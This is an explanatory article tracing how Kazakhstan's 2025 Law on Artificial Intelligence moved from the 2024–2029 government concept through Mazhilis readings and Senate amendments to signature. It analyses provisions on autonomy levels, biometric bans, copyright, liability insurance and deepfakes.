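# How Kazakhstan's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence was drafted and passed

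## From the 2024 policy concept to a deputies' bill

Kazakhstan's Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 230-VIII) covers the development, use and regulation of AI systems and is based on principles of security, transparency and accountability. Deputies introduced the bill in February 2025 in the Mazhilis, then the lower house of parliament. The Mazhilis approved it in a first reading on 14 May and passed it in a second on 24 September. The Senate, the upper house, returned it with amendments on 23 October, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November. The law took effect on 18 January 2026, the date the accounting firm EY (2025) had given after the signing.

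### How a bill became law in 2025

In 2025, Kazakhstan still had a two-chamber parliament, which has since been replaced by the single-chamber Kurultai. Under Article 61 of the constitution, the President, the deputies and the Government could introduce bills, but only in the Mazhilis. A ministry could not introduce a bill itself. Under Article 15 of the 1995 constitutional law on parliament, the Government as a whole had to adopt a resolution submitting the ministry's bill.

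The Mazhilis sent each new bill to its standing committees, and the full chamber could normally debate it only after the committees had given their conclusions. Deputies then voted in two readings. In the first they approved the general approach, which left the text open to rewriting, and in the second they voted on the detailed text. The constitution required two readings only for constitutional amendments and constitutional laws, but deputies used them for ordinary bills as well. On 20 March 2024, for example, the Mazhilis reported approving a bill on human trafficking in first reading and passing a law on lending in second reading.

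The Mazhilis needed at least 50 votes to adopt a law, a majority of all 98 deputies, however many were present. The Senate then had up to sixty days to approve the law or return it to the Mazhilis with new wording for particular articles. If the Senate approved the law, the text went to the President within ten days. If the Senate reached no decision in time, the law went to the President anyway.

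If the Senate returned a bill and a majority of Mazhilis deputies accepted the Senate's wording, the law counted as adopted by both chambers without another Senate vote. If the deputies objected, a conciliation commission worked out a compromise for both chambers to consider. Deputies who rejected that compromise could send their original text to the President only with a two-thirds majority, or 66 votes.

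The President had one month to sign the law or return all or part of it for another vote. If he did neither in that time, the law counted as signed. Two-thirds of the deputies in each chamber could override his objections.

Deputies could introduce a bill without the Government's consent unless it would reduce state revenue or increase state spending. For those bills, Article 61(6) of the constitution required a positive conclusion from the Government, meaning a formal opinion in favour.

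### The 2024–2029 concept

Before any deputy introduced an AI bill, the Government had decided that Kazakhstan should have an AI law. At an extended Government session on 7 February 2024, Tokayev gave the instruction that led to a national policy document on AI, according to the Prime Minister's press release *Concept for Artificial Intelligence Development for 2024-2029 adopted by Government*. Ministers adopted the document on 16 July, Interfax reported in *Kazakh govt adopts AI Development Concept until 2029* (2024). The formal resolution, No. 592, followed on 24 July.

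The adopted text is available in Japanese translation as the Government of Kazakhstan's *2024～2029年の人工知能（AI）開発コンセプト* (2024). Most of it concerns data, computing power, training and research, but one of its six directions is legal regulation, where the Government listed the gaps it saw in existing law. The 2015 law on informatization, which covers state and private information systems, defined an "intelligent robot" but not artificial intelligence. Kazakhstan had no ethical standards for the use of AI and no technical regulations or national standards for AI products. Legislators also had not settled how far the state would regulate AI, what powers each agency would have, or what rights, duties and liability the people and companies involved would have.

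Businesses had also asked how developers would get access to training data, how copyright would apply, and who would be liable for a decision based on an AI system's recommendation. They pointed out that it was difficult to prove an AI product was of Kazakh origin.

In reply, the Government set out what future legal acts should cover:

- definitions and the main ethical principles;
- state regulation of AI and the liability of those involved;
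- criteria for safe use;
- compliance of AI products with intellectual property law;
- simpler ways to bring AI products into use;
- prevention of criminal use;
- labels on results produced with AI.

It left the classification of AI products and their compliance with technical requirements to subordinate regulations. The deputies' bill, as later introduced in the Mazhilis, covered definitions, liability and notices to users.

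The concept is less consistent about timing. One of its principles is "adaptive regulation", under which technology comes first and regulation follows. The Government reasoned that light regulation had given some countries a technological advantage, and that states were gradually tightening their rules as AI developed. The concept allowed for faster legislation where ethical conflicts arose or experience with the technology called for it. Yet item 33 of the attached action plan set a deadline of December 2025 for adopting an AI law, less than a year and a half away, and made the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry (the digital ministry) responsible. Tokayev signed the law in November 2025, a few weeks before the deadline.

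### From the concept to the President's December statement

Some drafting seems to have started by the time ministers adopted the concept. The Astana Times article *Kazakhstan Focuses on Precision AI Development with New Law and Committee* reported from the July session that the digital ministry and the Mazhilis had developed a draft AI law. According to the newspaper, Digital Minister Zhaslan Madiyev said the draft covered ethical standards, state regulation, the legal regime and classification of "AI objects", state support and standardization.

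A complete bill probably did not exist at that point. The newspaper's wording places the drafting at the meeting itself, which cannot be literally right, and the Prime Minister's press release on the same session does not mention a finished draft. According to the release, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov told the Ministry of Justice to intensify work on AI legislation. The safer reading is that the ministry and some deputies were already working together on an outline.

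On 11 December 2024, during a visit to Astana Hub, a technology park for start-ups, Tokayev said it was important to set out the principles and ethical aspects of responsible AI use in legislation, and to ensure transparency and openness in the technology's development and use, according to Kazinform's *President Tokayev shares his vision of AI promotion in Kazakhstan*. In the reported remark, he set no deadline and named no one to write the law. His instructions to the Government on the same visit covered other matters, including datasets, money for Kazakh-language models, AI training and a council of international experts, according to Tengrinews' *Bring it to every citizen of Kazakhstan* (2024).

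Supporters of the bill later described this statement as a major influence on it. Sholpan Saimova, who heads the Institute of Parliamentarism's centre for public legislation, wrote in the institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan* that the priorities Tokayev had named formed the foundation of the draft. That may be true of the draft's principles, but the decision to legislate predated the statement, as the action plan had included an AI law since July.

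Bektenov soon spoke of the law as already in progress. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov on implementation of digital solutions* reports that he said in late December that digital projects would continue under the concept and "the new Law on Artificial Intelligence". El.kz's *Kazakhstan creates educational programs on artificial intelligence* (2024), published on 24 December, reports that he had ordered officials to strengthen work on the law.

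### The bill enters the Mazhilis

Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* reports that the bill reached the Mazhilis on 5 February 2025 and that deputies accepted it for consideration. Deputy Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva published an outline of its main provisions. Shortly before, Bektenov had announced at the Digital Almaty forum that an AI bill was in development and said it would provide a legal basis for innovation, balancing regulation with support for the industry.

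The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Introduces AI Regulation Bill to Ensure Human Oversight* (2025), published on 4 March, reported that deputies had introduced the bill. The report most likely concerned the bill's presentation in the Mazhilis on 3 March, which the Institute of Parliamentarism describes. The chamber had received the bill almost four weeks earlier.

Smyshlyayeva gave the March presentation and cited Tokayev's directives on AI as a reason for the bill. She said that regulation had to serve both security and development. Deputy Anas Bakkozhayev told the meeting that he feared AI because he expected it to weaken independent thought and national traditions. He also worried that chatbots could gather data whose exposure would threaten national security.

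The AI bill was part of a package. The Institute of Parliamentarism's *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»* comments on the AI bill together with two other drafts, one amending other statutes and one adding AI offences to the Code of Administrative Offences.

The bill's formal sponsors are harder to establish. The Times of Central Asia attributes it to deputies and calls Smyshlyayeva "one of its key developers", which implies there were others. Tengrinews mentions "the developers of the bill" without naming them or saying whether they were deputies. Neither outlet lists the signatories.

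### The working group

Smyshlyayeva also led the working group that prepared and revised the text. Saimova described its membership after the first reading, in an interview for The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Sets Stage for AI Regulation with New Draft Law*. Deputies, ministry representatives, lawyers, IT professionals and economists had contributed, she said. The organizations named as participants were:

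- Atameken, the national chamber of entrepreneurs;
- Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest telecommunications operator;
- National Information Technologies, the company that operates the state's e-government infrastructure;
- the Digital Kazakhstan Association and Kazakhstan's IT Companies Association;
- Yandex Qazaqstan, the local business of the technology company Yandex.

Saimova praised the discussions as open and said that all stakeholders had a voice, "from businesses to developers". The published list of members, which may be incomplete, includes no consumer group, human rights organization or trade union. Some members had a direct interest in the outcome. The government's action plan for the 2024–2029 concept had given National Information Technologies a part in preparing state datasets and launching a supercomputer, and the bill was to create a state-owned National AI Platform that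 would offer developers data libraries and computing power.

Meanwhile, the digital ministry consulted the industry. On 19 March 2025, El.kz's *Kazakhstan introduces law on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the minister and his officials had met IT companies and the Respublica party to discuss the main points of AI regulation. According to the report, their proposals would be used in further work on the bill, and more sessions with experts, industry and legislators would follow.

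### Who led the work

The same El.kz report presented the law as the ministry's own, stating that the ministry "is introducing a comprehensive law on AI", although its opening line credited the ministry, deputies and IT businesses together. The quoted statement is wrong about the procedure, because a ministry could not introduce a bill and the Mazhilis had already accepted this one six weeks earlier.

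Parliament handled the bill as an initiative of deputies. Smyshlyayeva presented it at its first reading on 14 May, according to Astana Hub's *Kazakhstan forms the rules of the game for artificial intelligence*. Ministers commonly presented Government bills, as the interior minister did with the human trafficking bill in March 2024. Deputies' bills were not unusual, and they accounted for 24 of the 100 laws that the Mazhilis adopted in 2025, its chairman said in The Astana Times' *Kazakh Parliament Adopts 100 Laws in 2025, Introduces AI Regulation* (2025).

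The formal label is weak evidence of who drafted the bill, however. An earlier deputies' bill, on digital assets, illustrates how closely the executive could be involved. In January 2022, deputies asked the Government for its conclusion on that bill. An official, R. Sklyar, replied that the digital ministry was preparing the conclusion and would clear it with other state bodies and the Presidential Administration before sending it to the Mazhilis.

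A conclusion of this kind on the AI bill would be good evidence of the ministry's part in it, but none of the reports on the bill's introduction mentions one. The constitution would have required one if officials counted the National AI Platform as new public spending. But the Government had already planned the platform in the 2024–2029 concept, so it could have argued that the bill added no spending.

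The executive and the deputies probably developed the law together, with the executive taking the first steps. The Government decided to have an AI law, set the deadline and made the digital ministry responsible for it, and the ministry was discussing the contents with the Mazhilis by July 2024. Smyshlyayeva and her colleagues then introduced it as a deputies' bill, which she defended in the chamber. It is still unclear who wrote the articles of the introduced draft. The El.kz report is too loosely worded to show that the ministry wrote them, and the deputies' right of initiative does not prove that they did.

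## The Mazhilis rewrites the bill between March and September 2025

The draft as introduced had 28 articles in seven chapters. Deputies kept most of its structure, but by September they had redefined AI, replaced a ban on fully autonomous systems and dropped two bans on biometric technology.

### The introduced draft

Parliament put the bill on its website in Kazakh. A Russian copy, stored as a Google document outside any official site, matches the Kazakh text in substance, with two small differences. The lowest risk level is "low" in Kazakh and "minimal" in Russian, and the Russian article on the National AI Platform lists the activities that the platform's service rules would cover, while the Kazakh article refers to services in general. Neither difference changes anyone's duties, so the Russian copy can reliably be compared with the later Russian text.

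Articles 4 to 11 set out seven principles:

- legality;
- fairness and equality;
- transparency and explainability;
- responsibility and control;
- the priority of human well-being and free will;
- protection of data and confidentiality;
- safety and security.

Some of these articles contained concrete rules. Under Article 7, anyone subject to a decision made using AI had the right to know how the automated processing worked, what its consequences might be and how to object. Article 8 required the owner, possessor (the person who lawfully holds and runs the system) and user of every system to keep it under their control, to the extent of their roles.

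Article 18 sorted AI systems by autonomy and by risk, which depended on what would happen if a system malfunctioned or stopped. The failure of a minimal-risk system would hardly affect users. The failure of a medium-risk system might make users work less effectively or cause them material damage. The failure of a high-risk system would cause an emergency or serious harm to defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives, and such systems had to go on the state's list of critical information infrastructure. This test left out harm from systems that work as designed. An employer's screening tool that ran without a fault but ranked applicants unfairly could count as minimal risk, although the ban on discrimination in Article 6 would still apply.

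The three levels of autonomy depended on who made the decisions. Assistants helped a user, who made every final decision. Semi-autonomous systems made decisions within limits set by a person, who could intervene. Fully autonomous systems made decisions regardless of preset parameters and were beyond their owner's control.

The draft prohibited the creation of fully autonomous systems in Kazakhstan and their release into circulation. The same ban applied to systems able to:

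- significantly distort people's behaviour through subliminal or manipulative methods that could lead to harm;
- exploit a person's vulnerability in order to harm them;
- score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics;
- build recognition databases through untargeted collection of personal data, including face images, from the internet or surveillance cameras;
- classify people by biometric data to infer their race, politics or religion for the purpose of discrimination;
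- detect emotions without consent;
- identify people remotely by biometric data, in real time, in public places;
- create and distribute output that Kazakh legislation prohibits.

Other laws could allow exceptions to the bans on social scoring, emotion detection and real-time identification. In Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*, the law firm GRATA International traced much of the list of bans to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It also pointed out that many systems already in use in Kazakhstan had some of the listed functions. Without criteria for applying the bans, owners could not tell whether their systems were legal.

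The National AI Platform would let developers use data libraries (structured or grouped datasets) and build, train and test systems in a controlled environment for a limited period. The Government would choose the operator, and state bodies other than the security services would have to give the operator access to their data. The draft did not mention computing power, although Smyshlyayeva presented it in May as part of the platform.

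### The Institute of Parliamentarism's objections

The Institute of Parliamentarism, which operates under the Presidential Administration, criticized the bill at length in an undated opinion that quotes the bill as introduced. Its broadest objection was that rules on AI belonged in the Digital Code, a general code of digital law then being drafted, or in another general act. The institute argued that AI was a technology used in many sectors, not a separate field of law. It also said the relationship between the bill and the draft Code was unclear.

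The institute also found the division of liability unclear. Article 8 made everyone who created or operated an AI system responsible according to their role. The institute asked who would be liable if a working system made a wrong decision: the developer, the operator, or a user who had misused it. Article 8 did not settle this and named no penalties, and the institute warned of a legal vacuum in which nobody bore real responsibility. That warning was overstated, because Article 24 made claims for damage subject to the Civil Code and the accompanying bill on administrative offences contained penalties.

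The institute objected to the phrase "information and communication technology" in the definition of AI. It argued that AI was a collection of methods, such as machine learning and computer vision, rather than a single technology, and proposed "a set of information and communication technologies" instead. It cited a 2020 Russian law on an AI experiment in Moscow, which defined AI as a set of technological solutions that imitate human cognitive functions and achieve results comparable to human intellectual activity.

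The institute also objected that the draft gave owners and possessors identical rights and duties without explaining the difference between them. Under the Civil Code, an owner may possess, use and dispose of property, while a possessor actually holds it but need not own it. The institute asked whether a possessor could modify or sublease an AI system, and told the drafters to distinguish the two terms or delete one. GRATA made the same criticism and added that the draft did not define developers.

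Article 11 required the output of AI systems to comply with Kazakh law, but people in Kazakhstan were free to use foreign platforms, which the institute considered beyond the law's reach. It proposed that anyone who used, introduced or distributed a foreign system in Kazakhstan should be responsible for its compliance if its output significantly affected Kazakh users. This would have given the authorities someone in Kazakhstan to hold responsible, but the wording could have covered an ordinary ChatGPT user as well as a company reselling the service.

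The institute also asked whether the National AI Platform was meant to be a development environment for state bodies, a regulator, or a support service for state and private users. It wanted procedures and deadlines for objecting to automated decisions, and it doubted that ordinary users could "control" a system whose algorithms they could not change.

Sholpan Saimova, an official of the same institute, was far more positive in public. After the first reading, she told The Astana Times that Kazakhstan was building "a responsible system centered on human rights and social well-being". Her comments are compatible with the written opinion, because she praised the bill's aims and principles, while most of the opinion was about drafting. But the published interview contains none of the institute's objections.

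### The first reading, 14 May 2025

According to Astana Hub's summary, Smyshlyayeva argued that the bill would protect citizens and provide legal certainty. She said predictable rules would raise confidence in AI and attract capital, and that the bill would also define the state's role, set basic ethical norms and give developers shared infrastructure.

Deputies asked whether regulation would hold back innovation. They were told that overly rigid regulation in the EU had driven research away, and that Kazakhstan would regulate only high-risk systems and treat the rest flexibly. But Article 15 of the draft required owners and possessors of all systems, whatever the risk level, to manage risks, secure the system, keep documentation and support users. Only the documentation requirements varied with the system's impact.

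Deputies also feared data leaks, since the platform would hold data in one place. They were told that users would have access only to anonymized datasets, under strict security rules. The draft itself did not require anonymization, so this safeguard would depend on the data management requirements that the Government was to approve.

Deputies asked whether the Criminal Code needed changing to address deepfakes. Smyshlyayeva said the current proposal would fine the owners of systems used to make them between 58,000 and 393,000 tenge, depending on the type of business, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan moves to fine creators of deepfakes under new AI legislation*. She said criminal liability would have to wait for an agreed legal definition.

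When deputies raised students' use of ChatGPT, they were told that the bill governed the legal environment, not teaching, which needed a separate discussion. They were also told that copyright in AI-made works would go to the system's owner, though the subject needed more study. The draft contained no such rule and only referred to existing copyright law. The text that deputies adopted in September denied copyright to works made without human creative input.

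Deputy Elnur Beisenbaev raised more practical worries. Tengrinews' *Deputies worried by AI "taking over" Kazakhstan* reports the exchange without a date, so it may have taken place at the March presentation. He put real unemployment at 12–13%, about a million people, and asked how the state would retrain those who lost their jobs to AI. He also asked who would be responsible if a patient died after a doctor had followed an AI system's recommendation. Smyshlyayeva promised to take his proposals into account, but the article reports no specific answer on jobs. She called liability the most basic issue and said that the bill covered it in broad terms and that details for particular industries would follow.

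The Mazhilis approved the bill in first reading that day. Astana Hub gives no vote count.

### From May to September

The text approved in May was essentially the draft as introduced. GRATA's analysis of it describes 28 articles, the original definition of AI and both biometric bans that were later removed. The three main changes therefore came after the first reading, and the institute's criticism had not yet changed the definition.

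Kazinform's *Kazakhstan mulls holding parliamentary hearings on AI in September* (2025) reports that on 25 June Smyshlyayeva sent the Prime Minister a formal inquiry about AI policy. She proposed assessing each economic sector's digital maturity before large-scale use of AI, creating model rules for different industries and making wider use of regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test technology under legal protection. Mazhilis chairman Yerlan Koshanov supported her and said deputies would take up the bill again in September, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to hold special parliamentary hearings on artificial intelligence*. He also proposed joint hearings with the Government.

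Those hearings took place on 26 September, two days after the second reading and too late to influence the Mazhilis text. Legal scholars had little more chance to do so. Al-Farabi Kazakh National University's *The First Academic Hearings on the draft Law* (2025) dates the university's discussion of the bill to 19 September, five days before the vote.

The Mazhilis passed the bill in second reading on 24 September. Neither The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Enacts AI Law, Parliament Weighs Opportunities and Risks* nor Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control* gives the vote count. The adopted text had grown to 31 articles, with new provisions on audits, machine-readable notices, copyright and access to computing power.

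Smyshlyayeva's summary went further than the text in places. According to The Astana Times, she said that audits would be mandatory and that high-risk systems would count as critical infrastructure. But Article 19 required an audit only from owners and possessors who wanted their systems on an official list of trusted high-risk systems. Deputies had also removed the requirement to put every high-risk system on the critical infrastructure list. Those that were on it now had to meet the same information security requirements as state systems.

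She also warned, according to Tengrinews, that sensitive information was leaking into open neural networks, and said the law would restrict their use. But Article 17 defines an open system as one whose architecture and parameters people may freely use and modify. ChatGPT's architecture and parameters are not public, so it would count as closed and the restriction would not apply to it. A separate provision comes closer to her aim by assigning legally restricted data to local systems, which run without a connection to public networks.

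### The new definition of AI

The draft as introduced defined AI as an information and communication technology that imitates or exceeds human cognitive functions to perform intellectual tasks and find solutions. The English version of the adopted text, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), defines AI as "the functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans", with results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual activity.

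Smyshlyayeva explained the change to the Senate on 23 October, according to the transcript. She said AI no longer fitted the idea of a technology or a set of technologies and was an entirely new entity that could exist outside digital systems, for example in biological media. The drafters had therefore kept the definition of AI out of legal relations and begun regulation with AI systems. They defined these systems as objects of informatization, a broad category in Kazakh digital law that includes information systems, so that existing rules would apply.

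In her explanation, she rejects both the original wording and the institute's "set of technologies". But the new reference to results comparable to human intellectual activity resembles the Russian definition the institute had quoted.

The change has little practical effect, because the law's duties apply to AI systems. The adopted text defines a system as an object of informatization that runs on one or more AI models, and a model as a software product. Biological AI would meet the definition of AI but fall outside most of the law because it isn't software.

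The definition of a model matters more in practice. It requires a model to be made for specialized tasks and to be able to adapt and learn from accumulated experience. A narrow reading could exclude general-purpose models, or models that stop learning once in use. Article 13 lets the responsible ministry approve criteria for what counts as an AI system, which could settle some of these cases.

### From a ban on full autonomy to special laws

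Deputies replaced the bill's three types of system with categories of low, medium and high autonomy. A highly autonomous system makes decisions that a person cannot correct or cancel, because its design rules this out or because doing so is technically impossible. Deputies also removed the ban on fully autonomous systems. Article 17 instead provides that laws will set the specific rules for creating and operating highly autonomous systems.

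In the Senate, Smyshlyayeva said such systems were not yet common in Kazakhstan and that only laws could regulate them, so the country would need legislation if it wanted driverless vehicles on its streets. She argued that no universal approach could work because the right rules depended on the industry. She had also cited driverless transport at the second reading, when she said it would soon need rules.

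This explains why deputies wanted a route to legal use, but the wording does not quite fit her example. If a passenger or remote operator can override a driverless car, its autonomy is only medium under Article 17, and the provision on special laws does not apply. The original ban would probably not have applied to such a car either, because it covered only systems that ignored preset parameters and were beyond their owner's control.

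The new rule also does not specify what happens before a special law exists. Smyshlyayeva's remarks suggest that operators would have to wait for one, but Article 17 contains no interim ban. Article 8 still requires owners, possessors or users to maintain constant control over their systems, which seems difficult when nobody can correct a system's decisions.

### The biometric bans

The list of prohibited functions shrank from eight to seven. Deputies replaced the ban on building recognition databases through untargeted collection with a ban on systems that collect or process personal data in violation of data protection law. Collecting face images from the internet may still be illegal under this provision, but only if data protection law already forbids it.

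The Mazhilis removed the ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public places and did not replace it. Other laws could allow exceptions to the ban, and an authority would have needed one to run live facial recognition. Under the adopted text, the authority must comply with data protection law, but the AI law requires no specific permission. Smyshlyayeva gave no reason for either change in her reported remarks at the second reading or in her answers to senators.

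Deputies made other parts of the list stricter. Manipulative methods no longer had to distort behaviour "significantly" to be banned. The introduced draft had prohibited creating systems and releasing them into circulation, while the revised text prohibited creating and operating them.

### Which criticisms the new text met

Deputies addressed several of the institute's smaller objections. They removed the phrase "information and communication technology" and the unexplained reference to "alteration of reality" in the definition of generative systems. They also clarified the National AI Platform's purpose with articles on hosting products and on access to computing power. These articles do not make the platform a regulator or require private companies to register their systems with it.

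The larger objections remained. Article 8 now referred to responsibility "established by the laws" of Kazakhstan, but still gave no method for dividing it among developer, operator and user. Owners and possessors kept the same duties, and the text defined neither term. Deputies did not add the institute's proposed clause on foreign systems, and the adopted text did not explain how the law would relate to the Digital Code.

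The new text gave users the right to an explanation of results that affected them, and the right to refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law required it. But it narrowed the right to know about automated processing and how to object. The introduced draft had given that right to every individual affected by an automated decision. The new text gave it only to a "user", which Article 1 defines as someone who uses an AI system for a particular function or task. A job applicant whom an employer screens with AI would not normally qualify, and would have to rely on data protection law instead.

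## The Senate returns the law in October 2025

Tokayev titled his 8 September 2025 address to the nation "Kazakhstan in the era of artificial intelligence". Senators met three days later to discuss how to carry it out, according to the Senate of Kazakhstan's *Deputies discussed the plan for implementing the Head of State's Address* (2025). When they took up the AI law on 23 October, Senator Suindik Aldashev reminded them of the address's main goal, a fully digital state within three years.

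The new Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, the successor to the digital ministry, represented the Government that day. Vice-Minister Dmitry Mun took the senators' questions, and Smyshlyayeva added to several of his answers.

### Three laws in one sitting

The Senate debated the AI law together with the companion amendments law and the administrative offences law because the three were connected. Bibigul Akkozhina presented them for the Committee on Economic Policy, Innovative Development and Entrepreneurship.

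According to the Senate's verbatim record, senators considered the AI law in a single reading and held three votes on it. They approved new wording for certain articles, then the remaining articles as the Mazhilis had passed them, and then a resolution returning the law to the Mazhilis. They handled the companion amendments law the same way.

Senators approved the administrative offences law in its first reading, and Aldashev then asked them to add the second reading to the same day's agenda. After a ten-minute break for a committee meeting, they amended that law and returned it too. None of the changes to it that Akkozhina described concerned AI.

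Before each vote on amendments, the chairman, Maulen Ashimbayev, asked whether anyone objected, and nobody did. The results appeared on a screen, but the stenographers did not write down the numbers.

Ashimbayev announced six amendments to the AI law, three to the companion amendments law and seven to the administrative offences law, for a total of 16. Prilepskaya's *Senate Returns AI Legislation to Majilis with 13 Amendments* reports only 13 across the legislation. That count may leave out the three amendments to the companion law, but the article does not explain it. The verbatim record does not include the committee's comparison tables, which would settle the question. Ashimbayev's figures are safer because he read them out immediately before each vote.

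### What changed in the AI law

The Mazhilis later accepted all the Senate's amendments, so the differences between its September text and the signed law are the senators' changes, apart from any editorial corrections made before signing.

| Article | Mazhilis text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| 15(2) | The documentation an owner or possessor must keep depends on the system's effect on citizens | It depends on the effect on individuals |
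| 15(3) and 16(3) | No such paragraphs | Owners, possessors and users also have the rights and duties set by other laws |
| 18(2) | Owners and possessors must minimize damage | They must prevent and minimize damage |
| 22(1) | Machine-readable forms record "legally significant information" | They record "information" |
| 23(1) | Works that AI systems create without a human creative contribution have no copyright protection | Works created using AI systems have protection only with a human creative contribution |
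| 24(2) | Liability insurance is voluntary | Liability insurance follows the laws of Kazakhstan |
| 27(2) | Owners and possessors of data libraries must obey the legislation on personal data and copyright | They must obey all legislation, including on those subjects |

The changes affect seven articles, although Ashimbayev announced six amendments. The committee may have counted the matching additions to Articles 15 and 16 as one.

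Akkozhina said some of the amendments were meant to bring the laws into line with existing legislation, and several in the table look like minor changes of this kind. For example, the additions to Articles 15 and 16 create no new duties. The change from "citizens" to "individuals" is more substantive because it makes clear that foreigners are included. Senators did not change the definition of AI, the rule on highly autonomous systems or the list of prohibited functions.

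### The duty to prevent harm

Article 18(2) applies when an owner or possessor of an AI system finds a risk connected with one of the law's prohibited functions, such as manipulation or detecting emotions without consent. The Mazhilis's version required them to act immediately to minimize damage and protect the public, including by suspending the system or shutting it down. Akkozhina said the Senate's wording also required owners and possessors to prevent damage, in order to rule out potential threats.

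Suppose a bank finds that an update could let its customer service system read callers' emotions without their consent. The signed law requires the bank to act before any caller is harmed, whereas under the Mazhilis wording it might have argued that it had nothing to minimize until harm occurred.

The Senate's amendment closed a small gap by making the emergency rule in Article 18(2) consistent with general duties already in the Mazhilis text. Article 11 required owners and possessors to take measures to exclude potential threats, and Article 18(1) included measures to prevent and eliminate the risks they had identified.

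### Insurance

The Mazhilis text made insurance against liability for harm caused by AI systems voluntary. Akkozhina told the Senate that the committee wanted compulsory insurance to apply alongside voluntary insurance, "in accordance with the laws" of Kazakhstan.

Some journalists reported this as a new obligation. Tengrinews' *Senate sends AI law back to Mazhilis for revision* described a "mandatory liability insurance requirement", and Kupbayeva wrote in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law* that the Senate had proposed mandatory cover. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, was closer to the text. It reported that the Senate had clarified that liability insurance should comply with Kazakh legislation.

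The senators removed the words "on a voluntary basis" from the insurance provision, Article 24(2), and left a reference to other laws. The signed article does not require anyone to buy insurance, and it does not state who must insure, for how much or against which kinds of harm. The senators also replaced "legislation" with "laws". Under Article 2, legislation on AI includes regulatory acts below the level of a law, so the change suggests that only an act of parliament, and not a ministry's order, could make insurance compulsory.

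Mun's remarks at the same sitting support this reading. Senator Bekbol Orynbasarov asked how the state would insure itself against faulty algorithms, which could cost the budget money and damage trust in digital services. Mun replied that the ministry had studied foreign practice and that the law provided only for voluntary insurance. That was true of the Mazhilis text but no longer of the wording Akkozhina had just presented.

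He thought it was too early to make insurance compulsory for medium-risk systems, because the ministry first had to analyse the market and the likely consequences. He said the ministry was working on a further version of the law that might make insurance compulsory for high-risk systems.

The Senate therefore allowed for a requirement that officials had not yet designed. Parliament amended the AI law in June 2026, but the official Kazakh text contains no note of a change to Article 24.

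### State systems and state data

Orynbasarov pointed out that Mun had not answered his question about the public sector. Mun then said that his ministry reviewed the specification, purpose and budget of every state information system, which ensured that a person made the final decision, and that no state system was set up to decide without a human signature. He gave the example of the tax authorities, which had used risk management systems for seven or eight years, with algorithms selecting cases for officials to check. By his account, the state was relying on human review instead of insurance, but he did not say who would pay if the reviewer also made a mistake.

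Senator Zakirzhan Kuziyev asked about the data, saying that state bodies publish conflicting statistics and would now feed them into the National AI Platform. Mun first replied that the ministry's AI assistants were 80–85% accurate. To improve one of them, the ministry had brought in 150 employees of public service centres to test it with questions and answers. Kuziyev said that he had not asked about this, and that if the statistics were wrong, the system's decisions would be wrong too.

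Mun then said that the heads of state bodies were responsible for the quality of the data and had to confirm every month that it was correct, and that "data auditors" from the national statistics bureau checked the databases. He accepted that some error would remain, because officials compile statistics monthly or quarterly while databases change every day.

### Copyright

The senators rewrote the Mazhilis rule that denied copyright to works created by AI systems without human creative input. Their version of Article 23(1) protects works created "using" AI systems only if a human contributed creatively.

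Neither version protects a picture made entirely by machine. The versions differ on works that people make with AI as a tool. The Mazhilis version left the status of these works to be inferred, while the signed law protects them on the express condition of a human contribution. It does not say how large that contribution must be. Smyshlyayeva told senators that authors would have to prove their contribution, and that she knew of no successful court cases abroad that could serve as a model.

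She also defended the rule on prompts, the instructions that users give an AI system. Under Article 23, a text prompt is a copyright work if it results from human creative activity. According to Smyshlyayeva, the prompts for a three-minute video can run to 100–200 pages and contain all the directing and script decisions, leaving the system only the technical execution. She said a one-line request for a video about autumn would have no comparable creative value. Most prompts fall between these two examples, and courts will have to decide where protection begins.

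Senator Asem Rakhmetova asked whether there would be platforms and licences to help authors control how developers use their works to train AI models, and how authors would receive compensation.

Under Article 23, developers may train models on a work unless the author or rights holder has prohibited it in machine-readable form. Smyshlyayeva said software had to be able to read the prohibition because AI systems read millions of items, and people could not check by hand which authors had refused or whether a developer had respected the refusal.

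She argued that training did not in itself infringe copyright, because a system learns from works much as a person learns from art. Any copy was temporary, she said, and the system did not reproduce the work or profit from broadcasting it. The law adopts her position by providing that training does not involve reproduction or any other use covered by the author's exclusive rights. It also excludes training from the exceptions for free educational and scientific use, probably to stop developers from citing them to override a refusal.

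This arrangement favours developers, since an author who does nothing in effect gives permission. A refusal printed in a book or sent by letter would not meet the requirement. Authors may struggle to attach a machine-readable refusal to copies that other people have put online. The ministry still had to set the procedure for using machine-readable forms. The law gives authors no right to find out whether a developer has trained a model on their work.

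Mun called licensing platforms a good idea that the ministry would consider in future. He also said that a developer who reused an author's characters or text in a commercial product currently had to notify the author. Article 23 imposes no such duty, and he did not name another law that does. Neither he nor Smyshlyayeva explained how authors would be paid, and Article 23 does not provide for payment.

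### Deepfakes

Senator Serik Shaidarov spoke about the spread of deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio and video made with AI. He said fraudsters were already using them in video calls to pose as relatives who urgently needed money.

Mun pointed to the law's labelling requirement and said further rules would go into the administrative and criminal codes. He then spoke about systems for detecting fraudulent calls and controls on imported SIM cards. Labelling can help people recognize content only when its creators follow the rules, and fraudsters have no reason to label their fakes.

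Ashimbayev interrupted to say that the issue was broader than telephone calls. He said social networks were full of fakes in which well-known people appeared to make statements or ask for donations, and that the authorities should prosecute the people behind the fakes for fraud, blackmail or illegal fundraising. He wanted parliament to take up liability soon after passing the law.

Smyshlyayeva agreed and said that deepfakes had been one of the reasons for regulating AI. She gave two reasons for leaving criminal liability out of the law. The deputies technically could not include it, because changes to the Criminal Code have their own procedure. She also said that many deepfakes are now so good that existing systems struggle to detect them automatically unless someone complains.

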